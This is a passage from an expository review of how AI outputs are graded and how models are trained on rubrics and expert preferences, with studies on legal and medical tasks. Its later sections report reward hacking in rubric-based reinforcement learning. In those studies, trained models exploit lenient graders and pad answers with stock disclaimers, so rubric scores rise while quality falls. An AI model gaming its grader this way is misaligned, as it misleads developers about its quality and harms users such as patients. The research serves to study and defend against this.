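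ProfBench gives mixed evidence that graders favour reports from their own model family. As a grader, o3 favoured its own reports over R1's by about 2 points. But Grok 4 graded R1's reports more leniently than its own, and R1 graded its own more harshly than Grok 4's. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, had the largest spread and marked o3's reports down by 14.5 points. Choosing a grader from another company may not remove the bias, so a developer has to measure it.

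Wang and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-120B as the grader because its spread was only 0.5 points and it was cheap. It graded half of ProfBench's 7,347 pairs of responses and criteria for $0.70, or about 0.02 cents per verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro did equally well overall but cost $41.46. Wang and colleagues put the cost of grading PaperBench, a test of reproducing machine-learning research, at $1,320.

### When graders prefer machine writing

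Some grader biases aren't tied to one model family. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, which Meta first presented in September 2026, Li, Jin and colleagues removed a section from well-written computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of similar length. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 each served as writer and as grader. The graders saw both versions in both orders and judged the machine-written section better in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which graded.

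Using a rubric made this worse. When GPT-5.6 wrote the instructions for writing a rubric for each paper, the machine-written section scored higher every time. The rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should mention. A model's introduction that covered the whole paper included most of them, while the original lost points for details its author had deliberately left out.

Li and colleagues kept the rubric but changed how the model wrote it. They assumed that the published sections were better than the machine versions and had another model, Kimi K2.6, revise the rubric-writing instructions over seven rounds. In each round, Kimi was given the cases where the published sections had scored too low and proposed a change to widen the gap in their favour based on real differences in quality. On five held-out papers, the published sections scored 4.2 points below the machine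 versions at first and 2.76 points above them by the fifth round. The new rubrics rewarded selecting what belongs in the section and keeping it short.

This shows that rubrics can lead a grader to prefer the originals. It is less clear whether they measure quality, because the procedure rewards anything that separates human text from machine text. The originals' lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for the best-written papers and 0.37 for the weakest, which is some evidence that they do. But after training a model on the first rubrics, Li and colleagues wrote a second set against that model's remaining weaknesses, and on this set seven of the nine other models outscored the originals. The criteria seem to detect the faults of the model they were fitted to more than the faults of machine writing in general.

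The human checks were very small. Li and colleagues compared sections by the trained model with sections by the same model before training, without knowing which was which, and preferred the trained version 16 times to 2. In the same test with stories, they preferred it 19 times to 1. Chance would rarely produce such lopsided results, but the researchers made all 38 judgements themselves, 18 of them about their own papers. Neither check compared machine writing with the originals. The claim that the graders were wrong to prefer the machine versions therefore depends on the published sections being better, which is plausible for good papers, but no independent reader tested it.

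### Applying a standard without supplying one

A language model can apply an expert standard consistently and at scale. In three runs on ProfBench, GPT-4.1's agreement with experts varied by no more than 0.2 percentage points. But a language model can't supply the standard, and consistent grading doesn't help if the criteria are wrong, as they were when Meta's first rubrics rewarded coverage.

For PanCanBench, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same guidelines and sample replies as the oncology fellows and had it write its own rubrics. Across 22 models, scores averaged 17.9 points higher on GPT-5's rubrics than on the fellows'. Grok 4 scored 95.2% on GPT-5's rubrics and 80.4% on the fellows', so a developer who used only GPT-5's would conclude that there was almost nothing left to improve. The ranking barely changed, with 18 models moving by one place or less. Machine-written criteria may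 therefore be adequate for choosing between models, but they don't establish that any model is good enough for patients.

A model grading with a rubric can penalise only the errors that the rubric's writers foresaw, and even the fellows' rubrics missed some. o3 had the highest rubric score, 82.3%, but made factual errors more often than OpenAI's GPT models. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran a separate check for factual errors. They split each reply into single claims, had two models look up each claim on the web, and counted an error only when both models rejected the claim. On 100 replies reviewed by hand, this check had a false positive rate of 5.8% and a false negative rate of 3.2%.

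## Comparing whole answers instead of scoring criteria

A rubric works only if its writers thought of the right criteria. Comparative judgement needs no written criteria. An expert reads two whole answers to the same question and chooses the better one, and enough of these choices produce a ranking of answers or models.

### From choices to a ranking

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone worked out the theory behind such comparisons in 1927. People find it hard to put a number on how heavy an object feels, but much easier to say which of two objects is heavier. Thurstone assumed that an object makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it. If two objects weigh nearly the same, people will choose each about half the time, and if the weights are far apart, they will almost always choose the heavier one. The share of choices each object gets therefore shows how far apart the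 two are, and the same reasoning applies to essays or legal memos.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simple version in 1952. Each answer has a positive strength $p$, and the probability that an expert prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the logarithm of $p_i$. An answer with twice the strength of another wins two times in three.

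Suppose six paediatricians compare three replies about the feverish baby. Answer 1 leaves out the doctor, Answer 2 leaves out the thermometer and feeding advice, and Answer 3 has everything but calls paracetamol "an antipyretic". These votes are invented:

| Pair | Votes | Observed share | Share the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 3 against Answer 2 | 4 to 2 | 67% | 63% |
| Answer 2 against Answer 1 | 5 to 1 | 83% | 80% |
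| Answer 3 against Answer 1 | 5 to 1 | 83% | 87% |

Software finds the strengths that make each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins, which are 9 for Answer 3, 7 for Answer 2 and 2 for Answer 1. If Answer 1's strength is set to 1, Answer 2's is 3.9 and Answer 3's is 6.7. Answers 2 and 3 did equally well against Answer 1, but the model gives Answer 3 a higher chance of beating Answer 1 because Answer 3 also beat Answer 2. Experts can skip some pairs because the model uses this kind of indirect evidence.

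Answer 1 had a higher weighted sum than Answer 2. In this example, the paediatricians ranked Answer 1 last because they could decide for themselves how much the omission of the doctor mattered.

However, the strengths are only relative. Multiplying them all by ten would not change the predictions, and one of the three replies would still have come first even if all of them had left out the doctor. The model also ranks every answer on a single scale, so it can't represent a cycle in which experts prefer the first answer to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

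### The case for each method

The main argument for comparison is that experts can recognise quality even when they can't list what makes an answer good. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. For example, people can pick out a familiar face in a crowd without being able to explain how. Yang and colleagues cite two writers on assessment who raise related problems with marking. Royce Sadler is concerned that criteria set in advance can leave out a merit or fault nobody expected. Alastair Pollitt doubts that complex work, such as an essay, always divides into parts that a marker can score separately and add up.

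Markers may not judge each criterion separately. If a brief makes a good first impression, a marker may score it more generously on every criterion, which researchers call a halo effect.

Schools already use comparative judgement for writing. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026) report that two people comparing the same pair of essays choose the same one about 85% of the time, and that AI judges agree with people 82% to 83% of the time. Their company runs such assessments. Children's essays may differ more in quality than two competent legal memos do, which would make the choice easier.

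The case for rubrics is mostly practical. Unlike a preference, a rubric verdict identifies what is wrong with an answer, and the same rubric can grade new outputs. An outsider can check each verdict or object to a criterion. A rubric can also set a minimum standard, which a ranking can't.

### JudgmentBench

Yang and colleagues tested both methods on the same legal tasks with the same pool of lawyers. To set a standard of quality that didn't favour either method, they instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate versions of each piece of work. They told it to vary six qualities together: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. The better method would be the one that recovered the intended order of the versions.

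The 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private test set owned by the legal AI company Harvey, and covered litigation and business transactions. The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one output at each level and either scored all three with the supplied rubric or compared all three pairs. The lawyers had to choose a winner even when the choice felt arbitrary. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

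| Result | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgements that match the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks with good ranked above intermediate | 93% | 60% |
| Tasks with excellent ranked above good | 83% | 53% |
| Tasks with excellent ranked above intermediate | 97% | 57% |
| Median minutes per judgement | 1.92 | 4.73 |

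The first two rows seem to describe different experiments. By rank correlation, comparison is almost perfect and the rubrics are almost useless, but by win rate, the share of single judgements, comparison leads by only 13 percentage points.

The measures differ because the rank correlation pools the lawyers' judgements on each task first, and the pooled result is reliable even though individual lawyers are only modestly accurate. Each pair of quality levels received about 17 preferences per task. If each lawyer were right two times in three, independently of the others, a majority of 17 would be right about 92% of the time. The actual pooled comparisons put 91% of pairs in the intended order. The correlation also exaggerates differences, because with only three levels, swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

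Pooling helped the rubrics much less. Averaging over more lawyers removes their individual errors, but the lawyers all use the same criteria. If those criteria give an intermediate memo as many points as an excellent one, adding lawyers will not correct the result. The pooled rubric scores put only 57% of pairs in the intended order, and the result was not clearly better than chance for any of the three pairs of levels.

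The correlation is therefore the right measure for a developer who ranks models using many lawyers' votes. If a client asks just one lawyer to choose between two drafts, the client should look at the win rate, which implies that the lawyer will disagree with the intended order one time in three.

### Length and the supplied rubrics

In 99.3% of the original comparisons, the output meant to be better was also longer. A judge who always chose the longer output would have beaten every method in the experiment.

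To measure the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their pairs again, with the excellent output unchanged and the weaker one rewritten by the model. The weaker output had been shorter than the excellent one and was now longer by about the same amount. The share of these pairs in which the lawyers preferred the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

A simple model splits the original advantage over chance into a part that goes with length, $L$, and a remainder, $Q$. In percentage points:

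$$50 + Q + L = 70.3 \qquad 50 + Q - L = 43.7$$

Solving these gives $L = 13.3$ and $Q = 7.0$, so about two thirds of the advantage was linked to length. If the two outputs had been equally long, lawyers would have preferred the excellent one 57% of the time. That is close to the 54.2% from rubrics. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the rubric scores also came from pairs in which the better output was longer, and no lawyer scored the reversed pairs with a rubric. The estimate is also uncertain, because the share of the advantage not linked to length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

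A preference for longer answers may be reasonable, because a longer memo may cover more exceptions and the rewritten outputs may have improved as they grew. But a median of 1.92 minutes leaves little time to read two legal documents closely, so some of the time saved may have come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer one.

The results also provide little support for the argument from tacit knowledge. If comparison worked by drawing on unstated expertise, the most experienced lawyers should have benefited most. Instead, those with at least 20 years' experience matched the intended order in 50.6% of rubric judgements and 55.7% of comparisons. For lawyers with four to seven years' experience, the figures were 55.5% and 74.3%. Senior lawyers may be less impressed by length, but nobody tested this explanation, and the senior group had only seven members.

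Better rubrics might have separated the levels of quality more reliably. The supplied ones had between 2 and 26 criteria per task, and a rubric with only two criteria can hardly separate three levels. When Yang and colleagues compared outputs from different levels one criterion at a time, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. In a sample of five rubrics, most criteria related to the six qualities, but mainly to completeness. The experiment therefore shows that these rubrics didn't capture most of the difference the prompts created, but it doesn't show that rubrics in general can't measure legal quality.

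All eight language models that the team tried as graders also recovered the intended order more often by comparing answers than by scoring them with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered it 89% of the time with comparisons and 46.5% with rubrics. For GPT-5.4, penalties were much of the problem. It awarded the excellent outputs 0.9 more points on average than the intermediate ones, but also deducted 1.1 more. When the researchers removed the deductions, it ranked excellent above intermediate on 83% of tasks, up from 37%.

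All six qualities rose and fell together in these outputs, but real documents are usually less uniform, and a brief can be deep but imprecise. GPT-5.4 still did better comparing than scoring when outputs had mixed qualities, but no lawyers judged those outputs. The tasks also covered only the kind of work that large American commercial firms do, so the results provide little evidence about family or criminal law, or about medicine. Lawyers rarely saw the same outputs, so the experiment can't show whether two lawyers would agree more often when comparing than when scoring.

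### GDPval

Comparing professional work can take much longer than it did in JudgmentBench. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and accountants. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average and often require spreadsheets, slides or other files. For the 220 public tasks, a second professional in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from a model and a human expert. Each review took 109 minutes on average, more than 50 times the median for a comparison in JudgmentBench.

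Two professionals agreed 70.8% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half agreement. Chance alone would produce at least 50% on this measure, so a chance-corrected figure would be no higher than about 0.42. OpenAI's machine grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time but did worse on outputs from OpenAI's own stronger models. Removing the labels didn't fully hide which model wrote each output, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

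In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying against the human experts 47.6% of the time. By spring 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Win rates do not show how bad the losses were, because a slightly weaker slide deck and a dangerous diagnosis each count as one loss. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to review the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. The reviewers most often judged GPT-5's work usable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of the ratings, the reviewer thought that GPT-5 should have won.

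As models pass the human experts, evaluators have started to compare the models with one another. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes GDPval-AA, an adaptation of GDPval in which a panel of judges compares models' outputs on the 220 public tasks. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that an earlier version used a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, as the judge. GDPval-AA's results are Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry strengths on the chess rating scale.

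In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, on this test, although Astra tied for first place on the company's overall index. On the standard Elo scale, a model rated 45 points lower than another is expected to win about 44% of comparisons between them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists no GDPval score. The ratings are anchored to another model rather than to a professional's work, so they show which model is ahead but not whether either is good enough to replace the professional.

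### Combining comparisons with criteria

Evaluators can combine the methods by using each for what it does best. In AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis uses pass-or-fail criteria to check whether a model followed the instructions, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. It separately compares submissions to judge which has the better analysis and which is better presented. These separate results showed that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol on the rubric and in analysis but fell behind it in presentation. For the fever question, a team could first reject any reply that doesn't send the baby to a doctor and then have paediatricians compare the rest.

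Graders can also read the rubric before comparing two outputs. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) applies this design to GDPval tasks, giving a machine grader the rubric and source files along with both outputs. Three such graders agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of pairs, but this doesn't show that the rubric brought them closer to professionals' judgments. Yang and colleagues suggest the same design for human experts but haven't tested it.

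In a third design, the expert chooses an answer first and then names the criterion that decided the choice. GDPval's professionals did something similar by writing detailed reasons for their preferences. Patwardhan and colleagues grouped those reasons and found that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting, which the win rate alone could not have shown. The team then told GPT-5 to render its files as images and check them before submitting. The stray black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

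The reasons experts give for their choices can also improve a rubric. If paediatricians who choose Answer 2 over Answer 1 keep giving criterion A as the reason, criterion A should be worth more than 5 of the 13 points. If their reason matches none of the criteria, the rubric needs a new criterion. The stated reason may not be the real one, though. A lawyer swayed by length might sincerely say the longer memo was more thorough. A team can check by reversing the lengths, as in JudgmentBench, and seeing whether the lawyer now finds the other memo more thorough.

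## Training models on expert judgements

Developers use experts' preferences and rubric verdicts both to rank models and to train them. For training, they either fit a reward model to the preferences and use its scores as the reward, or use the rubric verdicts as the reward directly.

### A reward model trained on preferences

A reward model reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns one number, $r(x, y)$. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, so the predicted chance that an expert prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. If the expert chose $y_w$ and rejected $y_l$, the loss for that choice is

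$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss. When both answers get equal rewards, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer's reward is 2 higher than the other's, and rises to 2.13 if it is 2 lower.

A Bradley–Terry ranking covers only the answers that experts compared, but a reward model works from the text, so it can also score answers no expert has seen. Trained on the six paediatricians' votes on the fever replies, it would ideally learn rewards of 0 for Answer 1, 1.4 for Answer 2 and 1.9 for Answer 3, and then give low rewards to other replies that don't mention a doctor. But the loss uses only the experts' choices, not their reasons, so the model may learn to penalise Answer 1's length or layout instead. Gunjal and colleagues point out that reward models tend to pick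 up such superficial features and need large numbers of comparisons.

When experts disagree about a pair of answers and a share $q$ of them prefers the first, the average loss is smallest when the first answer's reward minus the second's is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. This gap is 1.61 for a vote of five to one, 0.69 for two to one and 0 for an even split. The reward model therefore represents disagreement as a small difference in quality. A gap of 0 could mean either that the experts found the two answers equally good or that they were split between two standards, like the psychiatrists who disagreed about AI reminders.

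Majority voting discards even the size of the split. In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians chose between two answers to each of 7,034 medical questions. They were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest. Training a reward model on the majority choice alone would push the two answers' scores as far apart for a split pair as for a unanimous one. Training on the individual votes avoids this and requires no extra annotation. The choice of voters also matters. The pairs came with labels from ordinary chatbot users, and physicians agreed with those labels only 60% to 64% of the time.

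### From verdicts to an update

Lyu and colleagues used the physicians' choices to write rubrics instead, and trained on the rubrics with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO compares the rewards for a group of answers to the same prompt, usually 8 or 16, and gives each answer an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s}$$

Here $R_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\bar{R}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the model writes four replies about the feverish baby: the three from before and a fourth that gives little besides feeding advice in plain words.

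| Reply | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 (leaves out the doctor) | B, C, D, E | 0.62 | +0.08 |
| Answer 2 (leaves out thermometer and feeding) | A, D, E | 0.54 | -0.23 |
| Answer 3 (uses jargon) | A, B, C, D | 0.92 | +1.29 |
| Answer 4 (feeding advice only) | C, E | 0.31 | -1.13 |

For each token, let $\rho$ be its probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Training raises the average of

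$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

If the advantage is positive, making the token more likely raises the training objective only until $\rho$ reaches $1+\epsilon$. If the advantage is negative, making the token less likely raises it only until $\rho$ falls to $1-\epsilon$. These limits keep one batch of answers from changing the model too much.

This update makes Answer 1 slightly more likely and Answer 2 less likely, so compensation in the score now trains the model to leave out the advice to see a doctor. Every token in an answer also gets the same advantage, regardless of which sentence earned the points, so the word "antipyretic" in Answer 3 becomes more likely along with the advice to see a doctor.

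The advantages depend only on how rewards differ within the group. Dividing the points by 13 doesn't change them, because the division by $s$ cancels it. If all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt, even if they all left out the doctor.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues tested this method on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Models rather than experts wrote the rubrics. GPT-4o (for medicine) and o3-mini (for science) turned each question and its reference answer into a list of criteria, 7.5 on average. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer is about 150 mEq, so a criterion with the top weight requires that figure. If the reference is wrong, training rewards the model for recommending the wrong dose.

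"Rubrics as Rewards" trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using 16 answers per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the grader. In the main baseline, the same grader rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In the October 2025 version of the paper, the best rubric method achieved relative gains over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. A fixed list of four generic criteria, such as conciseness, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

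A smaller experiment shows where the gain came from. The team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, which have rubrics written by physicians, and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitate expert answers | 20.4% |
| Mark out of 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Mark out of 10, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
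| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Access to a good reference answer added 3.9 points to the model-written rubrics and brought them level with the physicians' rubrics. So expert knowledge mattered here, but it could reach the model through either a good answer or criteria. Criteria describing common mistakes made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect this is because a model has trouble predicting which mistakes are worth listing.

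The HealthBench gains could be inflated because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the final answers. A model that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's errors would also have scored well on HealthBench. The gain on the multiple-choice test doesn't have this problem, but it is much smaller.

### What clinicians' edits add

In ClinAlign, GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric for each question from the two answers and the physicians' majority choice. One physician revised the draft and another audited it until both accepted it. This took 111 physicians 632 hours, or about 5.4 minutes and $2.16 per rubric, which leaves little time to notice what a fluent draft omits. Lyu and colleagues then grouped recurring criteria into 119 principles, such as how to describe a possible emergency calmly, and had GPT-5.1 write new rubrics from the principles. They trained Qwen3-4B on each kind of rubric.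 The last column gives results on the safety and ethics part of another medical test, LLMEval-Med.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| Model drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Physician-revised | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| Written from the principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
| Same, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

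Most of the improvement on the hard questions came from the unedited drafts. The physicians' revisions added 1.7 points on those questions and 4.1 on HealthBench as a whole. Lyu and colleagues credit the revisions with making safety-critical behaviour more consistent, but the safety score was 3.6 points lower with the revisions than with the drafts. Extra questions helped more than extra editing, which is good news for anyone with a small budget for experts, provided that HealthBench scores measure what they seem to.

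In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) produced criteria from consensus among models, without clinicians. Three models from different companies each wrote 20 to 30 criteria, and a fourth model kept only those that all three had proposed in some form. Two medical experts, who didn't know the source of the criteria, reviewed them for only 17 questions. They rated 99.3% of the consensus criteria as clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those from a single model. As in RubricBench, requiring agreement discards good criteria that only one writer noticed, and it can't remove an error that all three models share.

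Under yes-or-no scoring, an answer that omits a drug's dose and one that states it wrongly both get 0, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Zhu and colleagues instead gave 1 point for correct content, 0 for missing content and -1 for wrong content. With the rubrics unchanged, this raised the average score over six medical tests from 49.3 to 51.5, and their final model wrote the shortest answers of those they compared. Correct content can still offset a dangerous error, since two correct points and one dangerous error average the same as one correct point and two omissions.

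They also dealt with groups in which every answer earned the same reward. The share of such groups grew from 2.8% in the first pass through the data to 7.7% in the third, mostly because every answer had a perfect score. They used a second grading prompt to compare these answers in pairs, in both orders. A consistent winner got an advantage of 1 and the loser got -1. The final model scored 39.0 on HealthBench Hard, up from 6.3 before training. Three evaluations of the same model ranged from 37.9 to 40.0, so the 1.7 points from ClinAlign's physicians could be noise.

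### Credits that a stronger panel rejects

All these gains depend on the grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI published in May 2026, examines what happens when the grader makes mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts with rubrics. In each field, GPT-4o-mini graded one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B graded another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the answers, but its verdicts were never used in the reward. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%.

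Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit and measured how many of those credits were undeserved:

$$E = \frac{\sum w\,N J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over all prompts and criteria, and $w$ is a criterion's weight. $N$ is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion now but did not 25 steps earlier, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel models reject it. The measure is conservative because $J$ is 0 if even one panel model credits the criterion.

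With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel judged that most of what the model newly earned credit for was missing from its answers. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The share also rose by about 25 points in medical runs that used GPT-4o-mini with larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

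Training with the weak grader improved the model at first. The panel's reward for the medical run rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising. The HealthBench score also rose at first, from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong grader, it reached 31.6%.

An ordinary validation test would have given little warning. Measured against medical experts' verdicts, GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 76.3, compared with 80.2 for GPT-OSS-120B and 79.7 to 80.9 for the panel's members. The answers in that test came from older GPT-4 models that nobody had trained against these graders. Training pushes a model toward answers that the grader misjudges, so a team should also validate the grader on answers from late in training.

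Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model explain each of 53,447 undeserved credits, then sorted the explanations into three kinds of error. The examples here are invented and use the criterion "tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby today".

| Grader's error | Share | Reply that wrongly earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Have a doctor look at her" (no mention of today) |
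| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | "A fever at six weeks can be serious" |
| Matches the topic or a related idea | 29.4% | "Speak to a pharmacist today" |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion in each category was nearly the same. Better graders seem to make the same kinds of mistakes less often. The largest category of error is another reason to split compound criteria.

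One undeserved credit can change the advantage of every answer in the group. If Answer 1 includes the line "a fever at six weeks can be serious" and the grader credits criterion A for it, the answer's reward rises to 1 and its advantage rises from 0.08 to 0.94, the highest of the four. Training then reinforces Answer 1 the most, even though it never mentions a doctor.

The panel also consists of language models, so it may share the graders' blind spots. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this objection by using tasks for which a program can check every answer exactly. Its researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on deliberately degraded checkers. In every repetition, training on a checker that gave credit too easily led to a lower true reward than training on the exact checker, and the difference was statistically significant in most repetitions. *Reproducing, Analyzing,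 and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead plants known biases in a rubric grader, so that researchers know in advance what the model might exploit.

### When the grader is right and the rubric is not

The second finding of Mahmoud and colleagues is more troubling because a better grader doesn't fix it. They took the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B and compared its answers with those of the untrained model on 500 prompts. When the three panel models judged with the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. (The paper's breakdown by majority vote, which leaves out ties, gives 86.3% and 82.2%.)

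Without the rubric, the judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | -0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | -0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | -1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | -2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | -1.02 |

The rubrics explain much of this pattern. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of content-rewarding criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error-checking criteria they met fell slightly. Safety disclaimers gained most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, since a model can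 add "consult a healthcare provider" to any answer. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and the number of incorrect claims also rose.

The effect was milder on HealthBench prompts, where physicians wrote the rubrics and 22.5% of the rubric weight goes to checks for unwanted content. The overall rating fell by 0.24 points, and judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on about 57% of prompts. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because nobody trained the same model on rubrics with more penalties.

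The 78.4% should also be treated with some caution. Judges working without the rubric were instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score an answer that listed many items but got several wrong below a shorter accurate one. This is sensible, but it favours the untrained model's style, and no physician compared the answers. Still, the experiment with ProRubric found a similar decline on criteria written by clinicians, so the prompt is probably not the only cause.

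### Stronger graders and evidence for credit

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in the science run, judges without the rubric preferred the trained model on only 37.6% of prompts. Cost limits how strong a grader a developer can use, because the grader has to read every answer at every training step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

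Even a newer grader may give credit for content that isn't in the answer. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the reply to ask where the patient lives. The reply only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marked the criterion as met. To measure how common this error is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit and deleted everything that satisfied the criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. Any team can run this test on its own grader before training.

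MetaRubric's grader gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1, for whether the reply satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether the facts support that content. The lowest of these becomes the criterion's score. A reply that only hints at seeing a doctor might get 0.8 for satisfaction but 0 for content, so it earns no credit. The method also revises unclear criteria during training, gives more weight to those the model keeps failing, and has a small second model answer factual questions using only the reply.

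Compared with plain GRPO, this raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical abstracts, by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points across three small models. But other variants of the training algorithm, without any of these checks, came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of MetaRubric on the same test. When Fan and Yoon removed only the evidence checks, the accuracy score on HealthBench Hard fell by 1.2 points, less than half as much as when they froze the rubric's wording and weights. The checks still rely on a language model's judgement, and Fan and Yoon ran each training set-up only once. The checks apply mainly to criteria in the rubric, and revisions may clarify a requirement but not add one, so the method can't fill a gap in the rubric.

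### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same grader but changes which criteria count. At each step, the software ignores a random 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria, the same ones for every answer in the group. If it drops B and C from the fever rubric, Answer 1 scores 2/7 and Answer 2 scores 7/7. If it drops A and C, Answer 1 scores 5/5 and Answer 2 scores 2/5. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion therefore no longer raises the score every time.

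On average, dropping a fraction $f$ of the criteria only shrinks the differences between answers, and GRPO's division by $s$ removes that effect. What remains is noise. Before that division, its variance for answer $i$ is roughly

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

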